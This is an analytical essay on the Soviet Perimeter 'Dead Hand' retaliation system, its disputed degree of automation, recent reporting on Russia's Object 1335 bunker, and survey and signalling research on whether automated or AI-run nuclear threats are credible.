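A 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson adds a time limit. Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command. If the sensors had detected an explosion but the line to the General Staff still worked, and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, because its designers assumed that someone with the authority to order a launch was still alive. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a deeply buried bunker, bypassing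 many officers of higher rank. In *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, the journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a spherical bunker who would have had to decide.

If they decide to launch, command missiles take off. Each carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order and authorising codes for 20 to 50 minutes as it flies over the missile fields. The United States had built a similar system earlier, using a Minuteman missile. By Korobushin's figures, the silos for the Soviet command missiles could withstand 240 kilograms of pressure per square centimetre, while those for the country's other land-based missiles could withstand just over 100. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, identifies the mobile versions that followed as Gorn and Sirena.

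The surviving missiles in silos launch when they receive the signal, without any action by their crews. Later versions of the system could also reach submarines, bombers and mobile missile regiments.

People therefore remained at the top, where the supreme commander had to issue the preliminary command, and in the bunker. Perimeter bypassed the dozens of regimental crews who would otherwise have had to carry out the launches, any of whom might have been dead, cut off or unwilling. The threat still depended on somebody in the bunker deciding to launch, but after that decision it was more certain to be carried out.

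The early design that the Soviet Union rejected would also have removed the decision made in the bunker. The supreme commander would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If no order to stop arrived within a set period, the command missiles would have launched automatically. This was supposed to guarantee retaliation if the leaders died, while letting them cancel the launch if the warning proved false.

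In the system as built, silence from Moscow only transfers the decision to launch to someone else. In the rejected design, silence would have been enough to start a nuclear war, and a leader who was alive but had a broken transmitter could not have prevented it. That design had an override on paper, but *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that the Soviet Union considered automatic operation potentially dangerous because nobody might be able to stop the sequence.

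### The test of November 1984

The designers flew the command missile seven times between 1979 and 1986, and all but one of the flights fully succeeded. The best-documented exercise of the whole chain took place on 13 November 1984, about two months before Perimeter entered service. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a *New York Times* article by Bruce Blair (1993), gave the first public account of it, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system and with American officials who confirmed key details.

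The General Staff sent what Blair called a "fail deadly" message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that kept lower-ranking commanders from launching missiles on their own, so the station could form a valid launch order. The station transmitted the order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. That missile flew to within radio range of a field of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One of the SS-18s then launched and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which had taken off 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

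The exercise proved that an order could get from a radio station to a missile without a crew at the receiving end. It is much weaker evidence about how the order would originate in a war, because the General Staff started the exercise deliberately and the sensors did not have to detect a nuclear explosion or a severed command line.

### What the witnesses said about the last step

Seven people who worked on the system or investigated it have described how the launch order would come about, and their accounts conflict.

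| Witness | Connection with the system | Account of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Blair (1993) | American researcher who interviewed designers and operators | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is automatic |
| Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear command, and Blair's source | People in a protected command post make the final decision |
| Korobushin (1992) | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Light, radioactivity and pressure trigger the command missiles and nobody has to push a button, but the system is off except in a crisis |
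| Kataev | Adviser in the Central Committee's defence industry department | Sensors trigger the command missiles once leaders have unblocked a "no-fire" mechanism |
| Danilevich (1992) | General Staff officer until 1990 | Planners considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Surikov (1993) | Missile engineer whose team designed the sensor trigger | The military rejected the trigger, which "was never realized" |
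| Hoffman | American journalist | Three duty officers decide, because planners who looked at a fully automatic version thought it crazy |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. Khodorkovsky reports that Yarynich later clarified what he had told Blair. The command missiles and the missiles they triggered could work without people, but people had to decide to launch the command missiles. Blair's "small team" fits this if its mechanical procedures included turning a key, and by 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic. Kataev described two ways of launching the command missiles. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), which summarises his interview, explains that the leadership could launch them directly when there was no time for normal procedures, and that the sensors could launch them only after the leadership had unlocked them.

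Korobushin's and Surikov's accounts are harder to reconcile. Korobushin said in December 1992 that the sensor-triggered system was in place. Nine months later, Surikov told Hines that his team had designed such a trigger, using seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then turned it down, apparently after he became Chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Surikov said that Korobushin, as an adviser to Akhromeev, had persuaded him to reject it.

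There are reasons to give more weight to Surikov than to Korobushin. An engineer has little to gain by inventing the rejection of his own work. Korobushin made his claim while answering a question about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy that published accounts linked to early attacks on the Soviet leadership. He told his American visitor that it "would have been futile". A general who wants a former enemy to believe that such attacks would fail has a motive to exaggerate. The interviewers taped the conversation in which Danilevich rejected the automatic trigger, whereas Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews survive only as notes.

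Even Danilevich was not entirely clear. At one point he described a missile launching after seismic activity showed that a massive strike had landed. When Hines observed that somebody had to push a button in the American version, Danilevich agreed, then called full automation "a dangerous business because automation is automation". He also thought it had become unnecessary, because better early warning and missiles ready in seconds would leave time to gather a group of decision-makers, and planners believed that a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage.

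Burr and Savranskaya note the usual weaknesses of oral history, including selective memory and the passage of time. The testimony alone does not settle the matter, but one document from the period helps.

### The Belyakov memorandum

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department that supervised the defence industry, wrote an internal paper on making Soviet strategic forces more effective. One of his complaints was the neglect of a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike system, which he called "extremely important from the military and political point of view". The top leadership would activate the system in a crisis, he wrote, adding in brackets "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig published the document in 2006 and compared the proposal to the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

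The proposal closely matches Schelling's requirements. The threat is conditional because the system strikes only if the country is attacked. The leaders give up the decision before the adversary has made its own, and they make sure the adversary knows. Limiting the automatic mode to crises also shortens the time the country is exposed to a malfunction, although a misread signal would do the most harm during a crisis. Nothing suggests that Belyakov had read Schelling, and someone trying to make a threat of retaliation believable could arrive at the same arrangement independently.

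Belyakov's sentence leaves open whether the leaders could have switched the system back to manual after telling the Americans it was automatic. If they could, the proposal had the same weakness as a machine with a stop code. If they couldn't, the Soviet Union would have been relying on the arrangement it had judged too dangerous when it rejected the early design for Perimeter.

The Soviet leadership did not adopt the proposal, and the memorandum is strong evidence that no such system was operating in 1985. Belyakov would have had no reason to complain about neglect if the forces already had a sensor trigger that the leaders could unlock in a crisis. The memorandum is particularly strong evidence against Kataev's claim that the Dead Hand was definitely operational by the early 1980s, because Kataev worked in the department that Belyakov ran. Khodorkovsky cites Podvig's view that no document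 shows the Soviet Perimeter ever working in a fully automatic mode.

The memorandum also fits Surikov's account of who wanted automation. Both describe people on the defence-industry side pressing for it, and Surikov adds that the head of the General Staff refused. Surikov gave no date for the rejection, so he and Belyakov may have been referring to different designs. But officers who would have had to live with an automatic system had good reason to be warier of it than the engineers who designed it.

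### Object 1335

The argument over automation revived in September 2026, when the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch, *The Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian organisation, published a joint investigation into a Russian command bunker. The bunker, which the Russian military calls Object 1335, is under the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen in the northern Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million documents that journalists gathered from a Russian procurement database. The journalists found that between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) adds that the documents mention at least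 24 underground chambers and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

The investigators relied on articles by Russian officers to determine what the bunker was for, because the steel and cable alone couldn't show this. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, had helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He wrote in 2022 that the military was preparing Perimeter's automation system at the site for experimental duty. A colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. Khalin also wrote, in a newspaper for missile veterans, that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes.

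The Russian words for "automated" and "automatic" are as similar as the English ones, but they describe different arrangements. In the automated mode, machines collect the information and transmit the order, but a person still decides whether to give it. In the automatic mode, once the leadership has switched it on and the conditions are met, the order goes out with no further decision. If Khalin is right, Russia now has the technical means to do what Belyakov wanted, but no public evidence shows that it has ever put the system into automatic mode.

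Podvig disputed most of the press's account. He wrote that Russia could not have reactivated the Dead Hand because it had never switched it off. The Dossier Center found a poster on the history of the site's military unit that supports him on the bunker's continuity. The poster dates the first proposals for a command post with "absolute" protection to 1975–1980 and the start of construction to 1982. Surveyors had confirmed that the rock was unusually transparent to radio waves, which would let buried antennas transmit through it. Podvig considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of running a nuclear force, not a sign of paranoia.

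He also denied that the automatic mode was new, writing that the capability "existed back in the 1980s as well". This seems to conflict with his 2006 comment that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". The two statements could both be true if the 1980s equipment could in principle have run without the last human step but nobody operated it that way. That would also explain why Korobushin said a trigger was in place and Surikov said it was never realised, though neither of them gave this explanation.

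Podvig doubts that the choice of mode at the bunker matters much if the officer, deep inside a mountain, has instructions to turn a key whenever a red light comes on. In the automatic version, the signal that lights the lamp goes straight to the launch circuit.

He worries more about the earlier steps, when the military assesses early-warning data and the leadership issues the preliminary command. These steps are already automated, and he thinks making them automatic could be a real problem. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes one step that may already be automatic. If satellites detect more than a certain number of launches, the warning might go to the highest commanders without the usual confirmation. Early warning is also easier to fool than the bunker's sensors, which check for nuclear explosions and a cut line to Moscow. Danilevich recalled that flocks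 of geese had caused false early warnings.

This is a good argument about where errors are most likely, but it understates the value of the person in the bunker. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger the Dead Hand, Korobushin replied only that the system was not on, but in a crisis it would be. A single accidental explosion and a failed communication line could then satisfy the conditions, whereas an officer might doubt that a full-scale American attack would consist of one bomb. Podvig himself acknowledges that Soviet officers sometimes recognised false alarms and mistaken orders. An automatic mode removes the chance for an officer to catch such an error, though the value of that chance depends on whether officers' training leaves them any room to doubt.

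### Insurance against decapitation

Perimeter preserves the threat of retaliation if the leaders are killed, but it does little if they are alive and lose their nerve. The attacker in the worked example holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above about 9 percent, so it could still attack if it thought living leaders were very unlikely to retaliate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker thinks it has an 80 percent chance of cutting off the Soviet leadership, that leaders who survived in contact with their forces would retaliate 5 percent of the time, and that officers in the bunker would do so 70 percent of the time. Without Perimeter, an attack on the leadership brings retaliation with a probability of 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent, so the attacker gains from it. With Perimeter, the cases in which the leaders are cut off add 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, and the total rises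 to 57 percent. Cutting off the leaders now makes retaliation much more likely than leaving them in contact with their forces.

But the attacker could strike elsewhere and leave the leaders alive with their telephones working. Perimeter would then not act, because the line to the General Staff would be intact, and the chance of retaliation would be the 5 percent chance that the leaders order it themselves. That would make the attack worthwhile again. The attacker could also threaten the leaders with a second strike, since the decision would still be theirs. In the automatic mode Podvig describes, confirmed explosions would be enough to trigger retaliation whether or not the leaders survived, so their willingness to retaliate would not matter as long as they could not switch the system off.

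Danilevich's testimony suggests that Soviet leaders might have lacked the nerve to retaliate as threatened. Soviet officials had said for years that they would answer a single American nuclear weapon with everything they had. He told Hines that these statements were made for propaganda and political purposes, and that if such a strike had happened, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". Perimeter as built would have allowed that discussion if the leaders had survived the strike.

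Yarynich saw this freedom as the system's main advantage. A leader with a doubtful warning and ten minutes to decide is under pressure to launch, because waiting may mean losing the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter, the leader can issue the preliminary command and wait. If the warning is false, no explosions follow and the officers in the bunker never receive authority to launch. Retaliation for a real attack will come even if the leader dies. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," Yarynich said in 2009, as quoted in History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

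Yarynich argues that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders an extra choice by making it safe to wait, whereas Schelling's commitments take choices away. The argument is persuasive but depends on leaders trusting the equipment enough to wait through the last minutes before a possible impact, and no public record shows how much Soviet leaders trusted it.

Secrecy is the other reason to doubt that Perimeter was much of a commitment device. The Soviet Union loudly declared that it would retaliate, but it did not announce the system that would have made retaliation possible after a decapitation strike. American intelligence had watched a test, but that is much weaker than a warning from Moscow about what would happen if its leaders died. In September 2009, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) still described Thompson's article as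 a "public unveiling". Blair had written about the system in a national newspaper sixteen years earlier, but by then it had been on duty for more than eight years and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

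## Whether adversaries believe an automated threat

If Moscow had announced an automatic retaliation system in the 1980s, the announcement could not have deterred American leaders unless they thought it at least possible that the system existed, that it was switched on, and that nobody would switch it off at the last moment. No government has had to judge such a claim in a real crisis, so the main evidence comes from survey experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz ran in Britain between September 2023 and October 2024.

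### The Estonia experiments

The scenario is set in 2030. The war between Russia and Ukraine formally ended in 2025, and Vladimir Putin still leads Russia. Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

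Half the respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision himself, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order to the Russian military. The other half read that the response would be "completely automated". Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. This group also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was on.

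Respondents estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported Britain joining its allies in crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz treat this as a measure of the threat's effectiveness, because a threat fails if people believe it but defy it anyway.

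They put these questions to 800 British citizens in September 2023. Because a real system might well have an override, they then dropped the sentence giving the computer the final decision, along with the matching sentence about Putin, and surveyed about 1,060 more citizens in February 2024. In October 2024 they used the milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. With so few MPs, they asked each one about both versions, in random order.

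| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Wording gives a computer the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
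| Effect on perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The September 2023 results fit Schelling's reasoning best. Automation made people think nuclear use was more likely, and it nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed crossing the line, from 10.9 to 20 percent. Still, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read.

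Automating the threat may also matter less than stating it plainly. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported responses to a vaguer threat that everyone in the September 2023 survey read first. In it, Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 percent after the vague threat to 45 percent after an explicit nuclear one. The two explicit versions differed by only about 5 points. A government could get much of the benefit by making its threats more explicit, without building an automated system.

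In the February 2024 survey, people still found the automated threat more credible. They were also less willing to cross the line, as expected, but that difference could be due to chance. This is a serious weakness, since a coercer cares about what the other side does. The missing sentence about the computer's final decision may explain why the two samples differed, but so may chance.

The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the computer was in charge. With 117 MPs, 9 points is equivalent to ten or eleven people. The average shift on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18 points.

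Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why MPs would back down from an automated threat they found no more believable than a human-controlled one. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a computer, which is unfamiliar and can't be bargained with, and so preferred a limited loss to risking catastrophe. Or they may have thought they could justify a retreat to voters more easily by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. A third possibility is that MPs expected a machine to be harder to stop after the first weapon. The question asked only about the use of at least one, so this would raise the expected harm without changing the probability they gave.

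If MPs wanted an excuse to back down, an automated threat could work even on politicians who suspect a bluff. A few weeks after the MPs answered, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that Russia's irresponsible nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. A leader who has said that publicly needs a good reason to back down, which an automated threat could provide.

### Fear of accidents

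Automation raised the public's estimates of how likely accidental and deliberate launches were by about the same amount. An accidental launch here means one that happens even though NATO has not crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this could help the coercer, because frightened people may be more willing to give in.

On a cool calculation, however, NATO should be deterred by the difference between the risk if it crosses the line and the risk if it doesn't. If automation raises both risks by 12 or 13 points, the difference stays the same, and NATO has no more reason to hold back than before. The difference can also be small. Under the automated threat, the MPs in *Out of the Loop* put the chance of nuclear use at an average of 39.1 percent if NATO crossed the line and the chance of an accident at an average of 28.2 percent if it didn't, so holding back would remove less than a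 third of the danger.

Respondents may not have compared the two numbers this way. They may have assumed that giving in would end both the crisis and the risk of an accident, which would be true only if Russia switched the system off afterwards.

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people see Russia as more threatening, favour more military spending and turn against nuclear disarmament. It had no significant effect on any of these compared with the threat that Putin controlled, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already pushes answers close to their limit. A government that has decided to make a nuclear threat may therefore see little extra political disadvantage in automating it.

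### What the respondents already knew

The most important limit of the experiments is that respondents did not have to judge whether the system was real. Schwartz and Horowitz told them that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was on, so the results describe how people react to a commitment that someone else has already verified. They chose this design to compare both kinds of threat in a strong form, and they acknowledge that uncertainty could make automated threats less effective.

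Even with that help, the MPs gave Russia only a 39 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon. If a machine is on and nobody can stop it, the chance that it fires when its condition is met should be close to its technical reliability. The MPs evidently doubted the intelligence, the equipment, or the idea that Putin would let a computer start a nuclear war without stepping in, but their answers don't show which.

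Schwartz and Horowitz also point out that British respondents should be harder to frighten because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to Estonia, and because Russia has made threats over Ukraine that it did not carry out. But they add that Russia has deployed Perimeter and accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes a reckless threat from Moscow easier to believe.

The hypothetical Putin is protecting an invasion, whereas Perimeter was meant to answer a nuclear attack. Most people already expect a country to retaliate for a nuclear attack, so there is less disbelief to overcome by automating that threat. Human threats can also be believable enough without a machine. At one point American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

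### The problem of proof

Outside a survey, an adversary has to judge for itself whether a threat is automated. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, set out the standard reasoning about signals between states. A threat is informative only if it requires a sacrifice so large that a state that didn't mean the threat would not make it, even if it expected to be believed. Announcing an automated launch system requires almost no sacrifice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that if automation gives a state leverage, other states have a reason to falsely claim to have automated. A bluffing state gets the leverage without the risk of a malfunction, so bluffing is more attractive than automating.

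How much an adversary's doubt matters depends on how much belief the system's owner needs. Suppose an adversary thinks that 20 out of 100 governments in the same position would automate retaliation and announce it, and that 40 of the other 80 would falsely announce that they had. An announcement would then be true in 20 of 60 cases, or one in three. If real systems work 90 percent of the time and bluffers never retaliate, the adversary should put the chance of retaliation at 30 percent.

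In the earlier worked example, an attacker would be deterred if it saw about a 9 percent chance that the threat was real, so even a widely doubted announcement would be enough. If the attacker's gain were half its possible loss instead of a tenth, the same formula would require 33 percent, and the announcement would fall just short. If all 80 of the other governments bluffed, every government would make the claim, so an adversary would learn nothing from hearing it.

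Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that adversaries need only see a reasonable chance that the automation is real. This is probably right when a state wants to deter an attack on its homeland, where the attacker's losses would far exceed its gains. It is less convincing when a state wants to hold conquered territory, because those who lost it may care a great deal about getting it back.

A state can't easily prove that its automated threat is real by letting an adversary inspect the system. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if a state did share it, the adversary would have no way to know that the deployed system ran the same code, or that no technician could disconnect it from the missiles.

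It is even harder to convince an adversary that no override exists. The owner would do best with an override that the adversary doesn't know about, because the threat would still deter and the owner could cancel the retaliation if deterrence failed. The adversary can work this out, and will suspect a hidden override whether or not there is one. An owner that has removed the override takes on all the danger of a machine it can't stop, but may gain little credibility because it can't prove the override is gone.

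Schwartz and Horowitz ruled out an override by stipulating in their surveys that a computer would make the final decision, but no government could make its enemies accept that premise just by stating it.

### Tests, statements and spies

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several ways to make the claim more believable, beginning with a demonstration. A state could invite foreign observers to watch sensors trigger the launch of an unarmed missile without human input. This would prove that the equipment can work, which would help if the adversary doubts the owner's engineering. It would not show that the system is on during a crisis six months later, or that the deployed version has no stop button. The owner would also have to explain what it was demonstrating, because American intelligence did not at first understand the significance of the Soviet test in 1984.

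A leader can also claim publicly to have an automatic system. If the claim later proves false, the leader loses face, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that even autocrats face some penalty for backing down. When a leader fails to carry out an ordinary threat, everyone can see that the enemy crossed the line and the leader did nothing. A leader who falsely claimed to have an automatic system has better excuses, such as a sensor fault or an incursion that didn't quite meet the condition. The penalty for bluffing is therefore probably smaller than for a threat the leader promised to carry out personally. A public statement shows that the leader is willing to risk embarrassment, but it is far from proof that the leader has given up control.

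Another option is to message the target government privately, which also added credibility in studies that Schwartz and Horowitz cite. A private message can't be meant to impress voters at home, but it is as easy to fake as a public one.

Intelligence from spies or intercepted communications is better evidence, because the owner did not choose to provide it. An intercepted order to activate the system would be strong evidence that somebody had switched it on. But a government can leak secrets on purpose to influence its enemy, and the enemy knows that. Spies would also struggle to rule out a hidden override, since the owner would tell as few people as possible about it. The Estonia scenario gave respondents intelligence of this kind, which they had no reason to question.

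A record of honesty might make a state's automated threats more believable over time. Schwartz and Horowitz reason that others will doubt a state's later claims if they catch it bluffing, and believe them more readily if its earlier claims proved true. But an outsider learns whether a nuclear system is real mainly by crossing the line that triggers it. If the system is real, there may be no later crisis in which its owner can benefit from having told the truth.

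A near-accident would persuade an adversary more than any announcement, because almost firing would show that the machine is on. But if the owner halts it in time, the adversary also learns that the owner can halt it.

Without proof that a state has automated its launch decisions, an adversary has to judge the claim by the circumstances. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be easier to believe from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a government that is losing a war and is desperate enough to gamble. They also think recent progress in AI has made such automation technically plausible. The main doubt is therefore whether leaders would allow it, since they seldom like to give up control over anything important.

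A government might prefer not to say clearly whether its response is automated. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this with American policy on Taiwan, which leaves others unsure whether the United States would fight. Hinting at automation is less risky for a leader's reputation than announcing it. But it also brings back the vagueness that Schelling warned against, so an adversary may cross the line by mistake.

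### Medvedev's "Dead Hand"

Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president from 2008 to 2012 and is now deputy chairman of its Security Council, made such a hint on 31 July 2025. Donald Trump had given Russia ten days to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine or face economic penalties, and Medvedev had mocked the ultimatum on social media. Trump told him to "watch his words" and called Russia and India "dead economies". Medvedev answered on Telegram with an allusion to the "fabled 'Dead Hand'", according to The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025). NV's *ISW exposes Russia’s calculated use of Medvedev’s nuclear rhetoric* translates the post as advice to Trump to revisit his favourite zombie films and remember how dangerous a dead hand can be.

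The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than foolish words. He told reporters that a former Russian president had made a threat and that "we're going to protect our people".

Trump's order to move nuclear submarines may not mean that the automatic threat had frightened Washington. Reuters' *Trump Orders Nuclear Submarines Moved After Russian ‘Provocative Statements’* reports that, before he announced the order, US officials had told the agency they were not taking Medvedev's comments as a serious threat. Only the public quarrel seemed to explain the order. If Medvedev wanted to make Trump more cautious, his comments had the opposite effect.

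The remark lacked nearly everything that makes a commitment work. Medvedev did not say what would trigger the system, whether it was switched on, or what Trump had to do to be safe. He also named a system designed to answer a nuclear attack, when Trump was threatening sanctions, so an American official could believe everything said about Perimeter and still see no connection between it and a ceasefire deadline.

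The Kremlin then weakened the threat further. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that everyone should be very careful with nuclear rhetoric and that President Putin's position was the definitive one (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says ‘everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric’*, 2025). This was sensible diplomacy, but it also reminded everyone that a person was in charge, and anyone threatening automatic retaliation needs to avoid giving that impression.

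Trump's reply was as hard to check as the threat. He didn't say whether he meant submarines that carry nuclear missiles or ones that only run on nuclear power. *Trump Moves “Nuclear” Subs*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concluded that they were almost certainly attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons. Jyri Lavikainen of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs thought they were probably the missile-carrying kind. Heather Williams, in CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*, argued that because nobody outside the US government could confirm that the submarines had moved, the announcement was a perfect example of cheap talk, a message the sender loses little by sending.

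In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) disagreed about its value, arguing that Trump's advisers had helped write a careful message that gave Russia reason to expect a strong American response to future nuclear threats. He may be right about the drafting, since the post gave Medvedev's current title, which Trump did not appear to know in an interview soon afterwards. There is less evidence that the message changed any Russian minds. Peskov said that American submarines are always on duty and that Russia did not regard the announcement as an escalation.

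Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists warned in the Reuters report that Trump was creating a "commitment trap" by raising expectations that he might turn to nuclear weapons if tensions grew. This is the ordinary, human way to limit one's own options, and Trump may have done it unintentionally.

Medvedev has since made a quite different kind of threat. In a November 2026 article in a Russian law journal, he argued that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider a nuclear strike. But he said Putin would "carefully weigh the consequences" first, as quoted in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026). *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Medvedev also spoke of analysing "all factors" and keeping any response in proportion to the damage.

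Medvedev gave up some credibility by stressing Putin's judgement, but he avoided having to explain why Russia had not fired when, by his own account, the enemy had already crossed the line. If he had claimed that a machine would fire automatically at that point, Russia's inaction would have shown the claim to be false. A threat that leaves the decision to a leader can still be believed after an enemy ignores it, which may be why officials who make threats often prefer this kind.

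### Drones in place of soldiers

Conventional forces can make a promise believable in an older and more visible way. Sterbenz and Trager describe tripwire forces, small groups of troops that a state stations where an enemy might attack. These troops are too weak to stop an invasion, but an invader would have to kill them, and public anger at home over their deaths would push the state into a full-scale war. The British-led NATO force in Estonia is at least partly a tripwire.

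Drones keep a state's pilots out of danger. By Sterbenz and Trager's figures, the United States lost a tenth of its aerial personnel in Vietnam but no pilots in 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015. This safety is a great advantage in war, but it makes it harder for a state to prove that it would fight. An enemy can destroy a line of drones without killing anyone, and voters are unlikely to demand a war over wrecked equipment.

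Sterbenz and Trager argue that the damage depends on who the opponent is. In their notation, a state will fight if *pv* − *c* is greater than zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* the value of what it would win, and *c* the cost of the war. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning something worth 50 has a *pv* of 40. If a war fought by soldiers would cost it 60, it won't fight, and its threats are empty. If drones cut the cost to 10, it can expect to gain 30 by fighting. Its opponent can see this and has good reason to believe the threat, even though sending the drones cost very little.

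Now suppose the opponent has missiles that would do another 100 of damage to the state's cities. Drones reduce the state's total losses from 160 to 110, which is still far more than 40. Sending drones to the border proves almost nothing about whether the state would risk its cities, because it puts only machines at risk. Sterbenz and Trager expect that between powerful opponents, willingness to risk soldiers' lives will become a stronger signal as drones make such risks rarer.

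They also see a danger in the easier case, where a strong state can fight a weak one at little loss to itself. The strong state may start making threats over matters it would once have left alone. Because it has so little to lose, it can't show that it is serious by running risks, so it will depend more on its reputation for carrying out threats. Protecting that reputation sometimes means fighting a war over something that didn't seem worth one.

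A state could try to make drones work as a tripwire by programming them, or the missiles behind them, to strike back if anyone destroys the drones. The program would replace the public anger that pushes a government to retaliate when its soldiers are killed. But an adversary can't inspect the program, so it has to rely on the owner's description of it. With soldiers, an adversary can photograph the barracks and count the people in them, and it has seen how countries react when their soldiers die.

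*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports that players in a wargame put their systems on different autonomous settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A commander who lets drones fire autonomously accepts that a clash may begin before anyone can prevent it, and hopes this risk will make the other side keep its distance.

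A software setting is a weak commitment because the commander can quickly change it back and an opponent can only guess at it from how the drones behave. A player in a wargame can announce the setting, but a real navy would have to convince a suspicious enemy. RAND concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, which fits the argument about tripwires. It also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. One exploratory game can't settle how real governments would see that change.

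Autonomous forces may also be poor at detecting when a threat has worked. RAND's researchers expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. A warship that slows and turns away may be giving in, but a drone could classify the turn as a tactical manoeuvre and fire. The next captain would then have less reason to turn away.

Conventional systems have one advantage in credibility, which is that adversaries can watch them operate repeatedly. A line of armed drones that fires warning shots at every vessel crossing a published boundary will encounter fishing boats, smugglers and the occasional patrol ship long before an invasion fleet. Other navies can see how the drones respond each time and whether their owner ever calls them off. After a few years, those navies would know far more about how the system behaves than anyone could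 safely learn about a nuclear one.

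## False alarms and two sides that both commit

A nuclear device that waits for an attack does not build up an operating record as patrolling drones would. The nearest substitute is the history of false alarms in the warning systems that people have run since the 1960s. In several of the best-known cases, sensors or computers reported an attack that was not happening. A device connected to them would have registered an attack and launched as its builders intended, without any error in its aims or fault in its launch mechanism.

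### Petrov's alarm and the order that nearly everyone ignored

On the night of 26 September 1983, the computer that processed data from Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack", and the alarm automatically went up the chain of command. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellite command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they could not see a launch in the satellite images. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

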